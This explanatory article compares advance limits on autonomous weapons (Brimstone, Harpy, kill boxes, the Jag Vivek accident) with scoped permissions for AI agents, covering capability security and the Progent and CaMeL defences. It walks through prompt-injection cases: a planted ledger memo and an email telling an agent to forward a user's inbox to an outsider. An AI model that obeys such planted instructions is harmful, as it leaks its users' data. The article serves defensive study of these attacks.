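# Engagement boxes and scoped permissions: limits set in advance for autonomous weapons and AI agents

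## What engagement boxes and scoped permissions are, and how they correspond

Engagement boxes are limits that people set in advance on weapons that will then act without further human approval, and scoped permissions are the equivalent limits for software. One weapon that works this way is the Israeli-made Harpy, a loitering munition, or drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. According to the think tank CEPA, the Harpy can hover over a specific area for up to nine hours, searching for transmitting radars, and can attack them without human supervision. So the people who launch it choose the area, its endurance limits the time, and it searches for one kind of target.

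Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design paper published by the internet company Cloudflare, describes an AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software) that checks a finance team's books every night. The agent fetches a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a short summary to the team's messaging channel. Before the agent starts, another program limits it to fetching that report, reading those two ledgers, contacting the processor's support desk about certain exceptions, and posting one summary in a set format to one channel. The permission expires after ten minutes at most, and the system refuses any other action.

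An engagement box is the set of limits, fixed before launch, on the area, time and class of target within which a weapon may attack without further approval. The target class is the kind of object that the weapon may attack, as its sensors and software recognise it. For software the general word is scope, meaning the set of actions and resources that a permission covers. There are several ways to put a scope into practice:

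- An allowlist names the permitted tools, commands or addresses, and the system refuses everything else.
- A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and networks an agent can reach.
- A spending cap limits money, computing or the number of actions, either per action or in total.
- An expiring credential is a digital proof of authority that stops working at a set time unless someone renews it.
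- A capability, in the computer-security sense, is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it.

Security engineers usually size a scope by least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the authority its task requires.

"Engagement box" is not a fixed term of military doctrine, and people seem to agree more about the idea than about what to call it. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux 2026), a US Army War College monograph, proposes a checklist for a commander's staff to work through before launching an autonomous weapon. The checklist covers flight paths, "engagement areas", how long the weapon may go without human contact, and which target types it may attack in each phase of the operation. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun 2024), written for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI,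 similarly lists limits on target types, space and time, and adds limits on the weapon's effects, such as the size of the blast.

Unlike "engagement box", "kill box" is a doctrinal term, and it means something different. In US joint doctrine, a kill box is a three-dimensional block of ground and airspace in which forces may attack surface targets without further coordination with the commander who set it up. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) describes its entire purpose as showing that coordination has already happened, so that crews can strike quickly. There are two types, which *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) traces to a 2005 manual. A blue kill box lets aircraft fire at the ground. A purple one also lets artillery fire into the area, usually with height limits that keep the aircraft and shells apart. Crews using either type must still follow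 the rules of engagement and the law of war, and the doctrine does not allow them to fire indiscriminately.

A kill box determines which friendly forces have to consult each other, and an engagement box limits what a machine may pick as its target, but "kill box" is not always used this way. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, calls an autonomous weapon's search area a "kill box". Around the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the term had become a general map reference, so controllers might send a crew to a "kill box" to refuel.

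### How the limits line up

For an exercise in January 2024, SIPRI made up a weapon called the Alpha-100 and asked a group of experts what limits it would need. As Bruun describes it, the Alpha-100 loiters over 20 square kilometres for up to two hours, looking for tanks and other armoured vehicles by their shape, heat and height. It is mainly for use in denied communications, when jamming or other conditions prevent a weapon from reaching its operator. The first three rows below use examples from the Alpha-100 and the accounting agent, and the last row is generic.

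| Limit on a weapon | Nearest limit on an AI agent | Example (weapon / agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Allowlist and sandbox | 20 square kilometres / two named ledgers |
| Duration | Credential lifetime | Two hours / ten minutes |
| Target class | Permitted type of action | Armoured vehicles / read, but do not change |
| Number of engagements | Spending cap | One attack per munition / a fixed sum per run |

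None of these pairs is exact. An allowlist names particular things that somebody has already looked at, while an area includes whatever is inside it, even vehicles that drive in after launch. People send a weapon to search an area because they don't know exactly what is there. The weapon can also be wrong about its location, because navigation drifts when jamming blocks outside signals. A ledger, by contrast, has a fixed name, although somebody can still tamper with its contents.

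Time limits correspond more closely, except in what happens when they expire. Once an agent's credential expires, the service stops accepting it, so what the agent does next matters little. A munition that reaches its two-hour limit is still in the air with a warhead, so someone must decide beforehand whether it will return, destroy itself or go inert.

The correspondence between target class and type of action is probably the weakest. Software can normally determine with certainty whether a request would read a record or delete it, but identifying a warm, box-shaped object as a tank is a guess from sensor data. The limits also restrict different things. A weapon has only one action, so target class restricts which of many possible objects it may attack, while type of action restricts which of possibly dozens of actions an agent may take.

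A munition that dives into its target can strike only once, so the number of attacks it can make is already limited. An AI agent can keep making payments, so someone has to build a counter to limit them. Limits on number also matter for weapons that fly in groups, and Deveraux notes that a United Nations expert group in 2023 listed the "scale" of an operation alongside its duration and geography.

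Permissions, unlike engagement boxes, can become riskier in combination, a difference the table doesn't show. Microsoft guidance published in July 2026 gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk when reviewed alone, but together they let the agent combine data and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole.

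### Why people grant the authority in advance

The main military reason for setting these limits before launch is that it may be impossible to set them afterwards. Michael Carey, in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), argues that approving each strike requires a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal (other estimates are 15 to 20 kilometres). Jamming there routinely cuts the operator's link, so the operator's role often ends when the drone locks on, hundreds of metres before impact. A boundary and an expiry time still work under jamming because the drone stores them on board and checks them using its own clock and an inertial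 navigation system, which estimates position from the drone's movements.

The essay goes a bit far in calling human approval of every strike "effectively dead". It also acknowledges that drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable have an unjammable link, and that there is still time for deliberate approval in quieter places. Jamming is also a problem for limits set in advance. If a village fills with refugees an hour after launch, the jamming that stopped an operator from approving the strike also stops anyone from redrawing the map.

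Even without jamming, a distant target is hard to find because it can move while the missile is in flight. The US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile, fielded in the early 1980s, flew towards a ship beyond the horizon. If it found nothing at the end of its flight, Work explains, it searched the whole area that the ship could have reached at top speed since launch. If the ship makes 30 knots and the missile flies for half an hour, the ship could be anywhere within a radius of 15 nautical miles, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. Doubling the flight time doubles the radius and quadruples the area, so a commander can't really choose the area and the time separately.

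Military leaders may consider a weapon too risky even when it is confined to a box. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System was an American munition for hunting missile launchers. It could fly out 70 miles and search 62 square miles for anything that matched its library of approved targets. It did well in testing, but Work reports that the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search area or mission time grew. A data link to an operator could have solved this, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something new to attack.

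The other military reason is speed. A defence system may have only seconds between detecting an incoming missile and having to hit it, which is often too little time for a person to decide.

Speed matters for AI agents as well. Silverlock points out that an agent with a database connection and internet access can read a table and send it to an outsider before a monitoring system designed for human speed reacts, so the check has to happen at the moment of the action. But most agents can reach their owners, whose attention is limited, and people who have to approve every step soon approve without reading. Advance permission for an agent is therefore more often a way to save effort than a necessity. Unlike a jammed drone, the agent can still stop and put the rare, serious question to a person.

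### What people mean and what the rule lets through

The intended set is the set of actions that the person granting authority means to allow. The checked set is the set of actions that the written or programmed rule lets through. The two should be identical but rarely are, partly because nobody writes down the intended set in full. A commander or a finance manager has never thought about most of the cases that could come up, and often the only way to learn what they meant is to ask them after something has gone wrong. The US military's definition of an unintended engagement depends on the idea of an intended set, since it covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets".

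A limit can fail in three ways:

- It is too loose if the rule admits something that the person did not mean to allow.
- It is too tight if the rule refuses something that the person did mean to allow.
- Someone has gamed it if they steer a forbidden case through the check.

Suppose, using invented counts, that the Alpha-100's area contains 20 enemy armoured vehicles and 80 other objects, such as tractors, lorries and wrecks. The commander wants the weapon to be free to attack any of the 20 and none of the 80. SIPRI's description gives the weapon an accuracy of 85 per cent in open ground and clear weather. If that means it classifies 85 of the 100 objects correctly, it gets 15 wrong. Say it misses 5 of the armoured vehicles and mistakes 10 of the other objects for armour. The checked set then has 25 members, and 10 of them, or 40 per cent, are objects the commander did not want attacked.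 The rule is too tight by 5 vehicles and too loose by 10 other objects.

The same 85 per cent would also fit a weapon that misses 15 armoured vehicles and never selects a wrong object, or one that finds all 20 and also selects 15 tractors. These weapons pose very different risks to people nearby, so a single accuracy figure isn't enough to judge a target class by. In cluttered surroundings the figure drops to 65 per cent, or 35 mistakes. At most 20 of those can be missed armoured vehicles, because there are only 20, so at least 15 must be wrong objects that the weapon selected.

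Suppose the enemy puts a sheet-metal hull and a heater on a parked bus, so that its shape and heat match the library. The checked set goes from 25 to 26. This is looseness in a sense, since the rule has again let through something nobody meant. A tester can estimate ordinary looseness from how often it happens by accident. But a low error rate in testing is weak evidence about gaming, because an opponent looks for the one useful gap and uses it on purpose.

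Correct recognition doesn't guarantee that a target belongs to the intended set either. The Alpha-100 isn't trained to recognise what it must not attack, and it cannot recognise people, so a tank beside a farmhouse passes the check just as a tank in an empty field does. A variant in the SIPRI exercise switches itself off if it detects a civilian object within 20 metres of the target. This brings the set of targets that pass the check closer to what a commander would want, provided the weapon detects the civilian objects nearby.

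In software, permissions tend to loosen gradually. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because this is quick and the job only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires permission to make changes. The team doesn't redesign the role and ends up granting broader access than it intended.

It is hard to tell whether a scope is too tight. An agent that keeps running into refusals may need more permissions, but Silverlock warns that repeated refusals alone are weak evidence, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. Unused permissions are also weak evidence that a scope is too loose, since some may exist for a rare emergency. For these reasons, in this design software proposes changes to a scope, a person approves them, and the changes apply only to later runs.

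The accounting agent also shows how gaming works in software. Someone plants a sentence in a ledger memo telling the reader to attach the full account history to a support case with the payment processor. This is prompt injection, which is text written so that an agent reading it treats it as an instruction. The agent was allowed to contact support from the start, so a fixed allowlist would have let the request through. In Silverlock's design, the list shrinks during the run. When the confidential settlement report arrives, the system holds it back until every checking component has confirmed that the routes to the processor and its support desk are closed. The agent then gets the report and goes on to the ledgers, and when it tries to open the support case, the system refuses.

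### Where the check happens

An enforcement point is the component that tests an action against the limit and can refuse it. It may sit inside or outside the constrained system. An instruction to the model such as "never send data to third parties" does not count, because the model may fail to follow it or an attacker may get around it. Silverlock's design has two enforcement points, both outside the model: the harness, which is the program that passes the model's requests to other software, and the network connection. If a bug in the harness lets a forbidden request through, the network connection should still block it. A weapon whose communications are blocked has no such outside check. Its clock, navigation and recognition software are all on board, so if a decoy fools the sensors, there may be nothing else to catch the mistake.

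Sometimes a limit exists on paper but no machine can apply it. According to Fillman and DeFore, a 2020 review found that the software issuing American airspace orders had no usable code for a kill box because it still used a 2004 version of its message format. Crews could not digitally carry out the instructions in manuals from 2014 and 2018, so units had made up their own workarounds.

Four questions are useful for comparing a weapon's limits with an agent's: what the limit covers, who or what checks it, what happens when the system reaches it, and when the system's authority ends.

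The last two, what happens at the edge and when authority ends, are easy to neglect. At the edge, the accounting agent gets a refusal, and any wider permission requires a new task. For weapons, the Lieber Institute essay proposes that a drone which crosses its boundary or outlasts its window should drop to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires them to finish within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and Deveraux reads it as meaning that a weapon which cannot get new guidance must destroy itself or return to base. A weapon eventually runs out of fuel whatever its orders were, but a software permission has no such physical limit, and Microsoft warns that temporary access with no expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

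## Missiles given an area to search: Brimstone, Harpy and the Jag Vivek accident

Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, can search for vehicles in an area that the crew launching it cannot see. Nobody guides it after launch in this mode, so the crew has to settle its limits beforehand. Mulholland (2006), in *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, lists what the missile needs: a target position (latitude, longitude and altitude), the distances at which it starts searching, stops searching and destroys itself, and an attack mode. Mulholland was the weapons leader of an RAF squadron that flew Tornado jets, and the briefing's diagrams show roughly this sequence:

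1. The missile flies out towards the target position without searching.
2. At the start-search distance, its radar begins to sweep the ground. Each sweep covers a line across the missile's path, and the missile's forward movement adds the next line.
3. Software on board classifies whatever the radar picks up. If it accepts something as a target, the missile tracks it and attacks.
4. If it accepts nothing before the stop-search distance, the missile stops looking, flies on, and destroys itself at the last preset distance (assuming the mechanism works).

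The crew therefore chooses the length of the search area, and the reach of the radar's sweep determines its width. The trade site Army Technology describes the start-search distance as a control on collateral damage, since the missile can pass over a village, for example, before it starts searching. Some other munitions have no self-destruct and go inert and fall, which leaves explosive on the ground.

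A Tornado could carry 12 of these missiles, and the attack mode determines how a salvo searches for targets. In a point attack, all the missiles search the same area. In an area attack, each missile uses the target position and the order of release to calculate a different search area. In a column attack, each missile is assigned a numbered vehicle in the line, such as the first, third or fifth. This depends on the missile counting correctly. If it mistakes a lorry near the front for a tank, a missile assigned the third tank will hit the second.

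Israel's Harpy also has a preset area, but it waits there for a target. According to CEPA, it attacks only within a holding area and a radio frequency range that an operator has selected beforehand. Brimstone sends out a radar signal and analyses the reflection, whereas Harpy detects signals from other radars, so its target class is essentially a band of frequencies. Harpy can fly for nine hours, roughly a thousand times as long as the first Brimstones, which flew faster than sound and covered their range of about 12 kilometres in around half a minute.

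CEPA and *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) disagree about what has to be predictable. CEPA argues that Harpy's behaviour is still predictable, because a person sets its rules and it can't learn or change them. Bode and Watts argue that weapons searching wider areas for longer make it harder to know where, when and against whom force will be used.

Harpy follows a fixed rule, so its response to a given radar is predictable. But the operator does not know which radars will transmit over the next nine hours or what will be next to them. Bode and Watts point out that it is unclear whether anyone has ever fielded Harpy in its autonomous mode, so this example is based on its design, not on a combat record.

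### Why the RAF added a laser

The RAF wanted Brimstone for a possible war with the Warsaw Pact. According to Think Defence, a British website on military equipment, RAF analysts in the 1980s expected Warsaw Pact forces to heavily outnumber NATO's, and any war to end before Britain could train new aircrew or get new aircraft. So each crew would have to survive several missions. A missile that found tanks by itself would let the crew fire from a distance and leave.

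Brimstone entered service in March 2005. In that year's trials it scored 21 hits from 22 firings according to Mulholland, or 30 from 31 according to Think Defence. With so few firings, 21 out of 22 is compatible with a true hit rate as low as about 77 per cent (the bottom of a 95 per cent confidence interval). The hit rate also doesn't measure how often the missile would attack a vehicle it should have left alone, a risk that mattered more in Afghanistan than it would have in a tank battle.

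*Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, a 2012 trade article from Defense Media Network, says new rules of engagement made the missile unusable. The rules required a person to watch the engagement until impact, and a school bus and a pickup truck full of insurgents look much the same to the missile's radar.

British officials were vaguer. In June 2008 the head of the RAF, Glenn Torpy, confirmed to an audience in London that Brimstone would get a new seeker to improve its capability against current targets. The Ministry of Defence told FlightGlobal that the work would make existing weapons suit their environment better. FlightGlobal added that the radar seeker and fire-and-forget mode had been a challenge for military planners since the missile arrived. The manufacturer's datasheet, MBDA's *Brimstone 18* (2018), is more direct and advertises an operator in the loop "to meet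 restrictive rules of engagement". Britain does not normally publish its rules of engagement, so the exact wording isn't available, but they were probably a large part of the reason for the new seeker.

Another reason, according to Think Defence, was that British forces in Iraq and Afghanistan lacked a small precision weapon for use against buildings and other targets without armour. The preset target class might let through a bus, and it left out most of what the crews wanted to hit.

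The upgrade added laser guidance. Somebody keeps a laser spot on the target and the missile homes in on the reflection, so a person rather than the missile selects the individual target, and can move the spot away if a civilian appears. The manufacturer had suggested a laser version in 2000, but the ministry did not take it up. When the ministry later paid for one, development cost about £10 million, under 3 per cent of the £370 million spent developing the original missile. Converting each missile cost another £35,000 to £45,000.

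The upgraded missile entered service in December 2008, and the think tank CSIS dates Brimstone's first combat firing to Afghanistan in June 2009. So the RAF had the original missile for almost four years without firing it in combat. The best evidence that crews did not use the autonomous mode in Afghanistan is a mission summary from the 2011 Libya campaign, quoted by Defense Media Network. According to the summary, crews in Afghanistan and Libya had fired the missile individually and with laser guidance until that mission.

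That changed on 15 September 2011 near Sebha, in the Libyan desert. NATO had located a large group of armoured vehicles, and Tornados fired about two dozen Brimstones that used radar to find separate targets. The crews saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, and CSIS lists no reported collateral damage. Some 16 missiles have no confirmed result, but the damage assessment was unfinished and some may have hit vehicles without setting them on fire. The mission was close to what the designers had in mind in the 1980s, with a lot of armour in one place and people who had already looked at what was there.

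MBDA never removed the mode, and its *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* still lists fire-and-forget attacks on several targets at once, alongside laser guidance and a mode that combines laser and radar. Think Defence reports that in October 2026 the ministry said the newest version of the missile was cleared for use on the Protector, a remotely piloted aircraft.

### The Jag Vivek

An area limit relies on someone knowing what is in the area. On 12 December 1988, a US Navy F/A-18 jet from the aircraft carrier Constellation fired a Harpoon, a radar-guided anti-ship missile, at a target hulk off Hawaii. The missile carried no explosive, but it hit the Jag Vivek, an Indian merchant ship bound for Singapore, near the radio room and killed a 36-year-old crewman.

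The accident happened in the Navy's Pacific Missile Range, a practice area of several thousand square miles. The Deseret News reported that the Navy had closed the area to commercial shipping. A Navy spokesman, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says*, said notice of the exercise had gone out four days earlier and the Navy had also broadcast warnings by radio. Standard practice was to survey the area for ships and aircraft before firing, and the spokesman found it hard to believe that nobody had done so that day.

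The Navy said the freighter was in restricted waters and "diverted" the missile from its target. It said the jet had fired close enough to the freighter's path for the missile to home in on the freighter instead of the hulk. The pilot launched from beyond visual range of both ships.

But the captain, P.M. Mirchandani, said the missile range had given the ship a course to steer and then, 40 minutes before the missile hit, advised that it was clear of the danger area. Navy officials could not confirm this but promised to investigate, according to a short item in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

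If the captain was right, the range's staff had been in contact with the ship and misjudged where it would be. If the captain was wrong, the notices failed to keep the ship out and the survey failed to find it. Either way, the missile stayed inside the range and hit a ship, as its limits allowed. The planners intended it to hit only the hulk, but the limits allowed it to hit any ship its seeker found. They had assumed the hulk would be the only ship it could find, because the area was supposed to be empty.

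A similar accident happened in May 2020, when an Iranian frigate's anti-ship missile hit an Iranian support vessel, the Konarak, during a naval drill in the Gulf of Oman and killed 19 sailors.

### How quickly information about an area goes stale

The Harpoon had a nominal range of 65 miles and flew at 684 miles per hour, so even a shot at full range would take less than six minutes, too little time for the ships to move far. The captain's 40 minutes is a much longer gap.

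A ship that moves at speed *v* for time *t* can be anywhere within a circle of area π(*vt*)², which is why the Tomahawk anti-ship missile's search area grew so quickly with flight time. The table gives this area for a ship that can make 20 knots. The last column is based on an average of one other ship per 200 square nautical miles, scattered at random. This density is invented, but it shows how the risk grows.

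| Age of the information | Radius (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) | Chance of at least one other ship in the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 2 | 13 | 6% |
| 30 minutes | 10 | 314 | 79% |
| 40 minutes | 13.3 | 559 | 94% |

A missile wouldn't necessarily hit one of the other ships, because it may find the right one first or never search the whole circle. But the people firing it can no longer rely on the target being the only ship around.

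The same circle applies to a target that stays still, such as a hulk. Any 20-knot ship within 13.3 nautical miles of the hulk at the last survey could be beside it 40 minutes later. To rule that out, the Navy would have had to survey the whole circle, plus a margin for the range of the missile's seeker, or look again just before launch.

Longer flights make this worse, because some of the delay comes after launch, when nobody can take another look. At the Harpoon's speed, a missile covers about 340 miles in half an hour. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile had this problem. Its radar seeker was very similar to the Harpoon's, according to the reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*. The missile flew a winding path, searched for the enemy's radar signals, and used its own radar to lock on to a ship.

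The Navy withdrew it in 1994, according to Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*, and converted the missiles to attack targets on land. Work notes that it was never used in combat, so there is no wartime record of how often it would have chosen the right ship.

A closed missile range is empty only if everyone hears the warning and obeys it, but some places are more reliably empty. Work gives the example of CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from 1979 that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It did not attack surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. Work considers the risk of hitting the wrong thing extremely low.

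Security engineers call a similar problem in software a time-of-check to time-of-use error. A program checks that a file is safe, someone swaps the file, and the program then opens the replacement. Programmers can often fix this by making the program check again when it opens the file, but a missile can only recheck its target if its sensors can tell a freighter from a hulk.

### How an enemy can exploit the target class

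An enemy's simplest defence against Harpy is to stop transmitting, because a silent radar is outside the weapon's target class. But a radar that is off can't find aircraft or guide missiles at them, and Harpy may be overhead for nine hours. Air forces use weapons like Harpy to suppress air defences, so they achieve much of their aim if radar crews are afraid to switch on.

A decoy has the opposite effect: it makes a worthless object match the target class. A cheap transmitter in the right frequency range could do this for Harpy, and an object that reflects radar like an armoured vehicle could do it for Brimstone. The attacker wastes a munition, and anyone near the decoy is in danger.

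Designers can respond by adding a second test, such as one using another type of sensor, but the weapon will then reject more real tanks. Suppose that a decoy has a 50 per cent chance of passing each test and a real tank has a 90 per cent chance, and that the tests are independent. Adding the second test cuts the share of decoys accepted from 50 to 25 per cent, but it also cuts the share of real tanks accepted from 90 to 81 per cent. The enemy also gains another way to hide a real tank, because making the tank fail either test is enough.

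Targets can also leave the search area. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System was a response to missile launchers that, as Work explains, hid, fired and drove off. If the ground allows it to drive in any direction, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres per hour could, after 11 minutes, be anywhere in a circle the size of the weapon's 62-square-mile search area. A larger search area would include more launchers, but it would also increase the risk that kept the weapon out of service.

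In July 2011 a Libyan government tank sheltered in an alley in the town of Djebel Nafusa. It was still in the target class there, so its crew were presumably expecting the attackers to avoid damaging the buildings. Think Defence reports that a single upgraded Brimstone destroyed the tank and left the surrounding buildings undamaged.

### Drones in Ukraine and their makers' claims

Many of the drones that fly through jamming in Ukraine do less on their own than Harpy. The operator chooses a particular vehicle, rather than an area to search, before the drone locks on. This is closer to Brimstone's direct mode, in which the pilot selects the target through a sight before launch.

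Some loitering munitions may be able to search for targets on their own, but it is hard to establish which ones do. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 types that at least 16 countries had acquired by 2023. Most manufacturers said that a person had to authorise each strike, and Bode and Watts concluded that forces did not appear to be using these weapons autonomously at the time. They found references to AI for only two of the types in service, the Turkish Kargu-2 and the Lancet-3, which Russia has used widely in Ukraine.

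Ukraine has also used the American Switchblade. In a later article, Bode and Watts quote the chief executive of its manufacturer, AeroVironment, as saying that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". This is a claim about what the company could build, not evidence that a soldier in Ukraine has ever given a Switchblade an area and a target class and let it select a target.

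The Kargu-2 has the most disputed record, though the dispute is over its use in Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel appeared to report that forces allied with the Libyan government had used it to attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out every mission in full, but it had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". CEPA notes that the panel offered no evidence for the autonomous attack. It also reports that an engineer on the project said privately that the drone wasn't programmed to attack without supervision.

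This evidence doesn't settle what happened. The advertisement is evidence of what STM wanted customers to believe, and the company had an obvious reason to change its description after the UN report. The engineer's statement is more specific, but the engineer is anonymous and has a stake in the answer. Video of a strike wouldn't help much either, since an attack looks the same whether or not a person approved it.

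Published specifications are also a poor guide to the limits operators set. Bode and Watts give ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres for current anti-personnel loitering munitions, and flight times of 15 minutes to six hours. Circles with radii of 5 and 50 kilometres cover about 79 and 7,850 square kilometres. SIPRI's imaginary Alpha-100 had an area of only 20 square kilometres. Unless an operator sets a tighter boundary, the fuel or battery is the only limit on where such a weapon can go. Bode and Watts want states to control the area and duration of these flights, and to keep munitions that select their own targets out of populated areas. Of the 24 types Bode and Watts catalogued, manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas.

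## AI agents given only the tools a task needs: capability security, Progent and CaMeL

Someone who starts a program can limit it to particular files and tools. Computer scientists worked out how to do this in the 1960s and 1970s, when many users began sharing one machine and needed protection from each other's mistakes. Progent and CaMeL, both from 2025, apply the same ideas to AI agents.

### Tickets and guest lists

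The term "capability" comes from a 1966 design for shared computers at MIT. In this design, each running job has a list of capabilities and can access only the objects on it. A capability points to one object, such as a block of stored data, and specifies whether the job may read it, write to it or run it as a program. The operating system keeps the list, so a job can't forge an entry.

A job can pass a capability to another job, and can narrow it first. The designers wanted this partly for debugging. Suppose a debugging program has to test a routine that is probably faulty. It creates a separate list of capabilities for the routine and copies in only those the test needs. If the debugger may read, change and run some stored code, it can give the routine permission only to run it. The debugger can't pass on a permission it doesn't have, and it can remove entries from the routine's list later.

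If A(*c*) is the set of actions that capability *c* allows, any capability *c′* made from *c* satisfies A(*c′*) ⊆ A(*c*). The set of allowed actions can therefore shrink but can't grow each time one program passes a capability to another.

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), liken a capability to a ticket. The usual alternative, an access control list, is more like a guest list that belongs to the object and names whoever may use it. The paper also set out design principles that security engineers still use, including least privilege and fail-safe defaults. Fail-safe defaults means refusing whatever nobody has explicitly allowed. If someone forgets to write a rule, the system then refuses access, which people tend to notice and complain about, instead of leaving a security hole they may never notice. Another principle is that the system should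 check every access to every object, because permission that was valid an hour ago may not be valid now.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates a weakness of guest lists with what Hardy calls a nearly true story. Around 1977, Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler also kept statistics on how customers used the programming language. To let it save those statistics, the staff gave it permission to write to any file in its own directory, which also held the billing records.

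Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the company and the user but no way to specify which it was using. The staff meant to let it write one file in the directory, but the rule let it write any file there.

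The rule was hard to patch. Banning the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning the whole directory would have blocked some legitimate requests. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

With capabilities, the compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and each user would give it a ticket for the output file. A user without a ticket for the billing records couldn't give the compiler one, so the compiler would never need to check file names.

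Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and capability systems are fundamentally different. They also relate confused-deputy attacks to information-flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted input doesn't influence trusted actions.

### Why an AI agent is a confused deputy

AI agents have trouble with this property because of how language models work. An agent acts with its user's authority while reading emails, web pages and files that other people wrote. The model receives both the user's request and a stranger's email as text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which words are instructions and which are only material to read. Semgrep's blog post *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that agents will multiply "confusable deputies at superhuman rates". Semgrep sells security tools,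 so it has a reason to sound alarmed, but the comparison with Hardy's compiler is fair.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a prompt injection. A user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email headed "TODOs for the week". The email asks for the agent to post a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack (a workplace messaging service). The agent looks up the user's Slack name and reads the last 20 emails. One contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the model treats this as part of its task, it calls the email tool, and the email service sends the inbox because the request comes from the user's own account. The agent then posts the summary, so the user sees a finished task and may never find out that the inbox was sent.

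The attacker only has to send an email, which requires less access than the user who overwrote Tymshare's records needed to run the compiler.

Removing the email-sending tool, which this task doesn't need, would stop this attack. But many tasks involve both reading and sending email, so the agent needs both tools. A programmer decided in advance which file Hardy's compiler would use for which output, while a language model makes such choices during the task, with the attacker's text in its input. Progent deals with this by writing narrow permissions for each task, and CaMeL by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions.

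### How Progent works

Progent is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call. It works like this:

1. Before the agent has read anything from outside, a language model turns the user's request into a policy, which is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, depending on the arguments (details of the call, such as the recipient). In the email example, the first policy allows a search for that one email and nothing else.
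2. An ordinary program compares each call with the rules. It applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule covers. No language model takes part in this step, so a persuasive email can't change the result.
3. After each call, a language model judges whether the policy might need changing. It makes this judgement without seeing what the call returned. If the answer is yes, it then reads the result and proposes a new policy.
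4. A solver, which is software that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two policies. If the new one allows only calls that the old one allowed, it takes effect immediately. If it allows even one call that the old one didn't, it needs approval.

The solver tests whether A(*P′*) ⊆ A(*P*), where *P′* is the updated policy and A(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows. An update that removes nine permissions and adds one therefore still counts as an expansion. The 1966 design imposed the same condition on capabilities, but Progent lets someone approve an exception.

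In the email example, the to-do list shows that the agent will also need to read recent emails, look up a Slack name and post a message. Adding these tools expands the policy, so it needs approval. Once the agent knows the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow posts only to that name, which needs no approval. If the planted sentence leads the model to propose an email-sending permission, the solver classes that as another expansion, and the approver can refuse it. Silverlock's accounting agent has a stricter rule, since any wider permission requires a new task.

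When Progent refuses a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message. By default it returns a message with the reason and an instruction to continue by other means. In the example, the agent then posts the summary.

Companies, developers and users can also write fixed rules by hand. These take priority over the rules the model writes, so a company could forbid payments to new recipients whatever the task.

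### How well Progent works

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, Slack, travel booking and office work. The benchmark gives an agent ordinary tasks and plants injections in the data the agent reads. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, attacks succeeded 39.9 per cent of the time without Progent and 1.0 per cent with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it.

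Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools. The model that wrote the policy allowed these tools, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person who didn't already know which tools to trust would have done better. When they used that knowledge to write the rules by hand, no attacks succeeded.

The 1.0 per cent figure comes from a setting that approved every expansion of permissions automatically. Shi and colleagues chose it to imitate a careless user, which makes it a hard test. But Progent formally guarantees that permissions can't grow without approval, which means little if approval is automatic. So the result is mostly evidence that GPT-4o writes sensible policies, and only weak evidence about the guarantee. When they froze the first policy for the whole task, 2.5 per cent of attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed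 the policies, no attacks succeeded, although they assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness.

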